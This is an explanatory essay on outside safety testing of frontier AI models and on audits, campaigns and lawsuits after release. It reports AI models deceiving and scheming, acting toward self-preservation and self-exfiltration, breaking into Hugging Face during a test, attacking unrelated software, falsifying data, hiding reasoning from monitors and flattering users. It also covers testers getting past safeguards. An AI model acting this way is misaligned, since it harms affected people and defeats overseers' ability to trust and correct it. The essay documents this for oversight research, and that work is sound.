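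Deeper access can save testers time. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts and a usage cap allows 500 attempts a day. A tester with level 1 access would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, because 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95. That would take six days, twice as long as AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. A tester with level 2 access could look up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text and estimate the chance of that answer from far fewer attempts. This works only for answers the tester has thought of.

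More information doesn't help in the same way. If a developer hands over hundreds of pages about training data at the start of a one-week test, the testers may not have time to read them. Documents also can't replace access to the model itself, because some hidden weaknesses are very hard to find from its answers alone.

### An early checkpoint or the final version

Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the model may change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could change significantly even within 20 business days. Testers who wait for the final version know their results apply to it, but they deliver them closest to launch. If the experiments on unfinished projects are a guide, that is also when resistance is strongest.

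AISI found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw. AISI was then unable to properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders had influenced the safeguards, but the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version that OpenAI called "railfree". Even with this access, METR did not consider its main measurement robust, because the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

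A staged release can ease the conflict between starting tests early and testing the final version. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing before general release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Testers then get a nearly finished model before most of the public does. If they find a serious problem, the developer can delay the wider release, which is easier than withdrawing a model that millions of people already use.

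### Access at the developer's discretion

Most of this testing depends on invitations. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. He attributes short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR understood that the company would check only for trade secrets, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public material, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

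A developer can also give a tester no time with a model before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development.

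Anthropic gave no public explanation for keeping its latest Claude model from UK pre-release testing. UK officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Security concerns are another possible reason, since AISI had reported weeks earlier that the previous Mythos model took unauthorised actions during AISI's tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that neither side has said whether AISI will get the model later.

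Only selected organisations can use Mythos 5.1, so a later test might still come before wider access. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a more restricted version of the same underlying model, to the public on the same day, so it is already too late for AISI to test for shared faults before public release.

### Testing during training

Even a long test of the final version comes too late if the model has already done harm. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that harm before release has become the main danger. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. He expects a capable model with the wrong goals to do damage during training or the developer's own tests.

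Outside testing in the week before launch comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes earlier in development. The main evidence is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. No person directed the attack. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

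METR made this argument before the incident occurred. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), it points out that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. An AI model can also endanger others while it is still inside the company, because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could act against the company's wishes. The risk of theft remains after training stops because the trained model still exists. METR therefore recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training and testing for dangerous ones before staff use it widely, in addition to testing before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues also focus on dangers that arise before release, and they expect developers to be the first users of the most advanced systems.

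The break-in is strong evidence that a model can cause harm before its release, but weaker evidence that earlier outside testing would prevent that harm. The harm came from a test, and testing a dangerous model sooner creates the same risk sooner unless the test environment is secure. Chan thinks earlier tests, stronger isolation and monitoring would all help, but that none of them solves the basic problem of containing something much smarter than its makers.

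OpenAI responded by moving some of its own checks earlier. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter controls on training and evaluations, and an alignment evaluation that could block the model before staff used it. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. The company controls the alignment evaluation, so it doesn't by itself give outsiders earlier access.

Apollo Research staff argue in *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a LessWrong post, that outsiders should assess models during training. They worry about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer. A model that learns to scheme during training may at first write out its reasoning, then stop as the habit becomes automatic. Testers who see only the finished model would then miss the written reasoning that showed the scheming.

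The post proposes that testers could examine checkpoints from different points in training, inspect the data and rewards that shaped the model, or review how the developer responded to warning signs. That review matters because a developer that repeatedly trains away suspicious reasoning may remove the evidence of a problem without fixing its cause. Testers could do all this during training, so it need not delay a release.

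The two large obstacles are that training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets and that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for scheming, even with full access. Testers can't develop good methods without access, and developers have little reason to grant it until good methods exist. The post suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets matter less, or letting developers run the outsiders' tests themselves. It gives a little over a 50% chance, based on judgement rather than measurement, that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. Apollo plans to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

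METR reached a similar conclusion from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI noticed and shared the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection, and a test just before release could not show which.

Testers who get access late can make it more useful by considering the risks of later models. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concentrated on whether further development beyond that model could become dangerous, which could still inform decisions about the next one.

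## What outside testing has changed before release

Outside testers often get a frontier model for only a few days, but they sometimes find serious faults. In spring 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic changed how it trained the model before releasing the finished version on 22 May, though it is hard to tell how much Apollo influenced those changes.

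### The warning about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception that its own tests might miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary. The snapshot deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked about it afterwards. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it schemed so often that Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

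Anthropic accepted the findings, which largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed the results "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts (a system prompt is a business's standing instructions to the model). In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and it never used ordinary instructions asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic said artificial details, such as toy company names, made the absolute risk hard to judge, but it still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

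While investigating this obedience, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out of post-training the only dataset that contained harmful system prompts. The company restored the dataset, decided that the omission was only part of the cause, and made several other changes to post-training. In one related test, a business instructed the model to deceive the business's customers, for example by selling them sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

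Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied instead on similar scenarios run with its own automated tool, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others it had released. It also reported that extreme acts of self-preservation, though rare and hard to provoke in the final model, were still more common than in earlier models. Those two statements may refer to different tests. A second round of testing by Apollo would have helped to show how the final model compared with earlier ones.

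In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one contributor called not hiring Apollo again "a strange choice". *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong post, gives a better reason than caution for a second test: an obvious fault can hide subtler ones. If the early snapshot deceived people partly because it obeyed bad instructions and partly for some other reason, Apollo could hardly have separated the two causes until Anthropic had fixed the obedience. Anthropic's own wording, "not entirely", allows for a second cause.

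It is unclear whether Apollo changed a decision. Anthropic's staff had found the same problem themselves, so the company would probably have repaired the training anyway. Apollo's advice was about a snapshot that Anthropic never released to the public, so the company neither clearly followed nor overruled it. It is harder to tell what happened with the advice against internal use, because people inside and outside Anthropic tried out versions of the model before release, and the snapshot Apollo tested may or may not have been one of them.

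### The documented cases

The table sorts the known cases by the size of the change. For comparison, it includes two cases in which the company's own tests prompted the decision.

| Largest change | Model | Who found the problem | What the company did | Who gives the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None reported | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI and Apollo | Published the findings and released the model | OpenAI |
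| Better tests | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Outside reviewers | Acted on 11 of 22 recommendations | OpenAI |
| Repaired safeguard | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | US government institute | Fixed two flaws within one business day | OpenAI |
| Repaired safeguard | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, mid-2025 | AISI | Made repairs after more than a dozen reports | OpenAI |
| Repaired safeguard | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Said it had fixed the flaw | OpenAI; AISI could not properly test the final version |
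| Redesigned safeguard | Claude models, 2025 | US and UK institutes | Restructured its filters | Anthropic |
| Added safeguards | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic and outside experts | Released it with stricter protections | Anthropic |
| Further training | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic and Apollo | Restored a dataset and changed post-training | Anthropic |
| Delay | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Held back parts of development and release | OpenAI |
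| Cancelled release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved it the month before its planned launch | OpenAI and the press |

Outsiders had at least a share in every change up to further training. For the delay and the cancellation, OpenAI credits its own evidence.

### Repairs to safeguards

Two government institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release: AISI and its American counterpart, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Their tests covered biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to act on its own. The system card confirms the tests but doesn't give the results. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of what the institutes' work had changed.

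The quickest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had used its early access mainly to learn how the system was built, and found the flaws by testing the version already on sale. The repair shows how fast a company can act on a precise report, but it is only indirect evidence of what happens before release.

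AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and then in GPT-5, with access to prototypes and other non-public material. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. In response, OpenAI changed some of the engineering and how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden content. AISI could then attack the repaired version, a second round that Apollo did not have with Claude Opus 4.

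The institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Most of their findings led to ordinary repairs, but one weakness was so general that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking a single method of attack. The redesign presumably took more than a day, but Anthropic didn't say how long.

Outside experts also contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against theft and misuse for weapons than it had applied to any earlier model. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out. Several outside red-teaming partners had reported that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested. Anthropic also relied on its own tests and consulted outside experts on the final results, so nobody can say how much each counted. When Anthropic repeated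 its biology-related test questions with the protections switched on, they blocked every harmful answer.

In November 2025, OpenAI published a wider account of its outside testing, covering independent evaluations, structured probing by subject experts, and reviews of the company's own methods. The reviews provide a count of suggestions that includes those the company turned down, which is very rare in this field. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models for anyone to download in August 2025, its researchers trained them to be as dangerous as possible to learn what a malicious user might achieve. Outside reviewers of that work made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent (75%) and two of the other ten (20%).

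That high rate suggests that OpenAI paid attention to what the reviewers thought mattered. But the reviewers were commenting on a study, and OpenAI responded by running better tests, adding data to the experiment and clarifying the write-up. These revisions did not change the models, though bad results from the new tests could have affected the decision to release them.

### Findings that changed nothing visible

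GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 with several unfavourable findings from outside testers in its system card. AISI had given the model very hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated setting where the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model attacked unrelated open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in two of 500 runs. No real project was harmed, because other AI models were simulating everything outside the exercise.

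OpenAI published the result and seems to have changed nothing in response. One reason may be that the model often remarked in its written reasoning that the setting could be fake, and AISI was still investigating whether this affected the model's behaviour. Another may be that the drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests clear instructions prevent most of the problem, although users don't always write them.

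AISI also warned that the model could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor without writing out its reasoning, and could better control what it did write. Both abilities could help a model avoid monitoring. OpenAI had similar evidence of its own, some of it worse. It released the model anyway because its other tests showed Astra to be more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions, and it promised not to accept a further decline beyond a limit it didn't name. AISI complained too that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning, which outside monitors would depend on, were missing in long simulated tasks. OpenAI published this warning but didn't announce a fix.

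In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But Apollo had three days for testing, and at the highest setting the model mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about how well the model would behave. A company can do little in response to such a finding except give the testers more time.

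Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. None found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Because the firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, their failure is more informative than an ordinary user's would be. A result like this changes nothing, but it can support a decision to go ahead with release.

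Some outside advice in the same system card concerned later models. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to prepare for a model that could help an expert create a new biological threat. The workshop added to the list of safeguards OpenAI is considering for such a model. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts when it set the provisional scores at which it would start to worry. On one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. Outsiders who help set a threshold before anyone knows a model's score may have more influence than those who comment afterwards, but these safeguards and thresholds are still untested.

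### A delay and a cancelled release

OpenAI had already held GPT-6 Astra back for several weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on the company's own scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model because of cyber concerns.

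OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the company's own assessment of the model and to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure the systems it ran on. It held back some larger training runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer, and the biggest of these restarted on 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the release was also gradual, with a limited set of organisations getting the model first.

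Outsiders had some part in this. Hugging Face was the victim of the incident, and METR investigated it. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's ability to attack real software and hardware, and OpenAI counts that work among the assessments behind its final "critical" rating. Irregular's results alone would not have settled the question, because the model succeeded on 86 of 226 challenges but never against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts saw it break into a hardened browser and operating system. The slowdown began after internal tests, before OpenAI had decided on the rating.

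Three and a half weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and the company confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for further directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, attributes the decision to problems found in internal testing.

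There is no sign that an outside tester caused the cancellation. The press didn't cause it either, since the newspaper was reporting a decision that OpenAI had already made. Outsiders might have influenced the decision indirectly. AISI had just reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes exceeded its instructions, which was one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel its successor. The Hugging Face break-in had made that kind of fault very embarrassing, and OpenAI had raised its standards afterward. But nobody involved has connected the decision to an outside finding.

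The case suggests that a finding close to launch can still change the decision to release. In the experiments on unfinished projects, people became less willing to stop as completion approached, yet OpenAI stopped a model it meant to release within weeks. Stopping was probably easier than usual. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two cheaper models on 22 September, so it had new products to sell. Few if any customers could have depended on the unreleased model, and OpenAI could probably reuse much of the work in a later one.

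### Why safeguards change first

Cost is part of the explanation, because a developer can repair a filter without retraining the model. But post-training is also fairly cheap to repeat, so the type of finding must matter too. Someone who gets past a filter can hand over a record of the attack, and the company can rerun it after the repair to see whether it still works. OpenAI asks its private red-teamers for such records and has a rapid-repair process for them. By contrast, Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 concerned a tendency with several possible causes. Anthropic needed multiple rounds of training to reduce it, and then had to judge from its own tests whether it had succeeded.

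Problems that start in pretraining are even harder to fix, even when a company's own staff find them. Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in one of the company's research papers. About 150,000 transcripts from that research had got into the pretraining data without the text explaining that the scenarios were fictional. Anthropic left the pretraining as it was and added a small corrective dataset afterwards, which removed most, but not all, of the behaviour. It also had to stop relying on tests related to the paper. It began marking such transcripts so that it could filter them out of the data for future models.

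Sometimes developers rely on a safeguard instead of a change in training. If Claude Opus 4 believed that it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it would usually continue. Anthropic addressed this only very late in training, and the behaviour largely remained in the released model. The company accepted this because it trusted its security measures to stop any real attempt.

When tests suggest that a model is more dangerous, both companies' safety policies mainly require stronger protections, and the company can release the model once it considers them sufficient. A frightening result about biology can therefore lead to a new filter without changing the launch date. Delaying a launch also costs revenue and may help a competitor, whereas repairing a safeguard often allows the launch to go ahead. The delay to GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern, since OpenAI used the time to strengthen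 its safeguards and then released the model.

Testers' influence also depends on their assignments. OpenAI assigned its four private firms to find jailbreaks, so their work could normally lead to a repair at most. Apollo went further and gave an opinion on deployment, but Anthropic had no duty to follow it.

### How far to trust these accounts

All the cases in the table come from two companies, and in nearly all of them the company itself is the source. A developer that publishes nothing can't appear in the table, however often it ignores its testers. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for publishing safety reports late or not at all. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in full, which exposed it to criticism that a more secretive company would have avoided. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor made the same point, calling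 companies that admit no risks far worse.

Companies also choose which findings to describe. For example, if testers reported 40 faults and a company fixed 20, the repair rate would be 50%. But if the company published only 18 of the fixed faults and six of the unfixed ones, readers would see a rate of 75%. The gpt-oss figure of 11 out of 22 covers only one review, but it is more useful than any single success story because OpenAI also disclosed how many recommendations it had not acted on.

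System cards can also understate what outside testing changed. Companies leave out some fixes because describing them could help attackers or because they seem too routine. A finding about one model can improve the next. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on its new models, so a firm that found nothing wrong with GPT-6 Astra may have helped to strengthen it a year earlier. And a company that expects testers to look for deception has a reason to look for it first. Anthropic says that Apollo's findings matched its own, and this kind of preparation may be part of the reason.

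The testers could correct the record, but they depend on the same companies, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Apollo's experience is mildly reassuring. It gave Anthropic about the bluntest advice a tester can give, Anthropic published it, and eight months later Apollo was testing Claude Opus 4.6.

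## Audits, lawsuits and public pressure after release

Before release, the developer decides who may test a model, but afterwards anyone who uses the system or suffers from its mistakes can find a fault and complain about it. Most of the abandoned AI systems on public record were already in use when their owners gave them up, although Collingridge expected control to be slow and costly by that stage.

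### When organisations abandon systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandoned systems in a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the descriptions of organisations' responses for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal" and found 143 cases. They removed 52 of these, for example because the organisation had only updated the system or had later brought it back.

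Of the remaining 91 systems, organisations dropped 77 (85%) after deployment, about 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of the 91 decisions (48 according to the paper's text, 45 according to its table). This feedback was often a backlash on social media, criticism from civil rights and privacy groups, or investigative journalism.

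The researchers also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. Respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, and only one of the 12 had reached deployment.

| | Public database | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned systems | 91 | 12 |
| Ended at or after deployment | 77 | 1 |
| Ethical concerns contributed | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback contributed | 45 or 48 | 6 |
| Problems in development contributed, such as unsuitable data | 23 or 26 | 11 |
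| Organisational reasons contributed, such as new priorities | 3 or 10 | 8 |
| Shortage of money, time or expertise contributed | 4 | 6 |

Stakeholder feedback played a part in about half the cases in both samples, but the stakeholders were probably different people. In the survey they could be clients, specialists or fellow employees, and two of the six projects were tools for software engineers. Most of the survey projects ended for internal reasons, often several at once.

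The practitioners described five more projects that went ahead although they thought the organisation should have stopped them. One practitioner had warned that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

The samples differ mainly because the public rarely hears about a project that ends inside a company. Suppose organisations abandon 300 projects before release and 17 after it. If journalists report all 17 later cases but only one in 100 earlier ones, the public record will contain 20 cases, and 85% of them will have ended after release, when the true share is about 5%. The database therefore proves that late abandonment happens, but not that it is more common than early abandonment.

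The survey has the opposite weakness. Its practitioners volunteered through professional networks and described projects they knew from the inside, so they may not have known much about outside criticism. Twelve projects are also too few for reliable percentages.

Neither sample shows how often complaints succeed. The 91 abandoned systems are only 4% of the database, but many of the other entries may concern faults that didn't call for abandonment. It is also hard to tell whether feedback caused a decision. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, worried about misinformation, but when the university took it down, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, as Chappidi and Singh report.

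The count also leaves out smaller changes. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product but kept the rest, so it isn't among the 91. Outside input after release probably changes many more systems than it shuts down.

### How campaigns succeed, and what happens next

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm. In 24 of them (60%), an organisation had abandoned the system in at least one place, usually after deployment. The researchers chose the cases for their variety and good documentation, so this figure is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

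Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. They acted faster on consumer products than on systems that officials used to make decisions about other people, who often didn't know that an algorithm was involved. The US National Eating Disorders Association, for example, abandoned its chatbot Tessa soon after an Instagram user described the chatbot's harmful advice. The association's head of communications first accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after other users objected.

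Tessa was also easy to remove because little else depended on it. By contrast, when American courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people.

Publicity can speed up a decision about a system that has been running for years. The Associated Press reported on a tool that Oregon's human services department had used for four years to predict child maltreatment. A US senator immediately asked the department about racial bias, and within two weeks of the article the department had decided to stop using the tool. Campaigns through the courts took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people receiving home care spent 2,000 hours on their case.

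When owners announced a system before using it, critics sometimes persuaded them to drop it before it did any harm, so Johnson and colleagues don't conclude that critics should wait for release. Missouri gave early notice of a plan to allocate home care by algorithm. Legal aid groups and researchers asked nurses to fill out the proposed assessment for patients, and used the results to estimate its effects on 1,200 people before the state began using it. An announcement and some realistic data can give outsiders the specific knowledge they usually lack at an early stage.

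Abandoning a system after release often comes too late for the people it has already affected. In most cases where a system was abandoned after deployment, its owner did not revisit its past decisions. Employers, for example, did not reconsider applicants whom a discarded hiring tool had rejected. Among the exceptions, British exam boards replaced grades that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud.

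A supplier can also sell an abandoned system to other customers. Palo Alto, California, ended its contract with PredPol, whose software predicted where crimes would happen, but dozens of other American cities still had contracts. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Another police technology company bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and kept versions of the software. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer dropped it, so their 24 successes include systems that are still in use.

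### The Gender Shades audit

These case histories can't show what the owners would have done without the criticism. The follow-up to Gender Shades, an audit of facial analysis products, comes closer to showing this because it included companies that the first audit had not named.

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products were already on sale. The researchers used pictures of parliamentarians from six countries, chosen so that women and people with darker skin were well represented. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The researchers sent the results to the companies privately in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

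*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" in this table is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
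| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because none wanted to be the company that had not improved.

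The comparison is suggestive, but nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it's unclear whether they had improved too. The companies named in the first audit may also have already been planning updates.

By October 2019, Amazon had also been through a public audit and had released a new version of its product. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested that version on photographs of 80 celebrities, along with products from Microsoft and Clarifai, a company that no public audit had covered. The gender gap was 0.5 points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's result is not directly comparable with its earlier one because the photographs were different. Still, small gaps at both audited companies and a large one at the unaudited company are what one would expect if audits prompt repairs.

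The repairs seem to have been narrow. When the same products guessed people's ages, the gap was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. But Clarifai's gap on age was only 11 points, so unaudited companies did not always have larger gaps.

The size of the improvement also depended on how errors were counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Such differences are a good reason for the original auditors to repeat a test themselves.

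Better accuracy did not settle whether companies should sell these products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its face-comparison feature for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law. These decisions came more than two years after the audit. Campaigners had used its results in the meantime, but the timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies more.

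Some of the changes lasted longer than others. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the features that predicted gender, age and emotion. Microsoft withdrew both the task on which it had almost eliminated the gap and the one on which the gap had remained large.

*Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by Buolamwini's advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League, lists IBM's departure from facial recognition among the project's results. But IBM returned to the market in 2023. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would eventually match faces for immigration officials and the police. IBM denied breaking its promise, saying the system was not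 general-purpose and was not for mass surveillance.

Amazon's suspension is also narrow, covering only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. When FedScoop asked about the FBI's work with the company, Amazon said it had not relaxed the policy.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Developers can act much faster when they control the only copy of a system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its own testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, then withdrew the update within days.

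The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had combined several changes to post-training, one of which rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

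OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched despite its testers' doubts because a small number of trial users had responded favourably, and it later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI received outside input before the launch, but that input favoured the release. A rating records whether someone liked an answer, and people often like flattery. The same users might have given a more useful warning if somebody had asked them to describe the model after a week of conversations. Consulting people earlier doesn't help much if the questions can't reveal the problem.

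OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April and monitored its use over the weekend. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's sycophancy was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users, AI experts and former executives, some of whom had seen the model support delusions and destructive ideas. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

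User feedback was one of the signals OpenAI was monitoring, so outsiders clearly contributed, though the company might have noticed the problem from its own data. The reversal was also unusually easy because OpenAI still had the previous version and customers had used the new one for only a few days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a large number of users does not by itself make a change difficult.

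OpenAI also promised to change how it approves models by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before launch. It said problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when the metrics were good. The company had previously used some of its tests for deception mainly to track progress.

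In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was deceptive, which is consistent with that promise. But nobody involved has linked the cancellation to the events of April 2025. The clearest effect of the users' complaints is still the return to the earlier version.

### Lawsuits over harm to minors

A lawsuit can put financial pressure on a company whether or not the public is paying attention. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, changed its product twice after families began to sue.

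The first suit came in October 2024 from the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with the company's chatbots. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the same day the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors. It could hardly have designed them in a few hours, so the suit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than its content. The company may have started work on the measures because of the death or because it expected to be sued.

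A year later the company went much further, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for everyone under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, minors could chat for up to two hours a day.

| Date | Pressure on the company | Change by Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's family sues | Measures against sexual conversations with minors, the same day |
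| October 2024 to October 2025 | More families sue; regulators ask questions | — |
| 28 October 2025 | Two senators announce a bill | — |
| 29 October 2025 | Lawsuits continue | Time limit for minors; ban announced |
| 25 November 2025 | Lawsuits continue | Ban on open-ended chats for minors takes effect |

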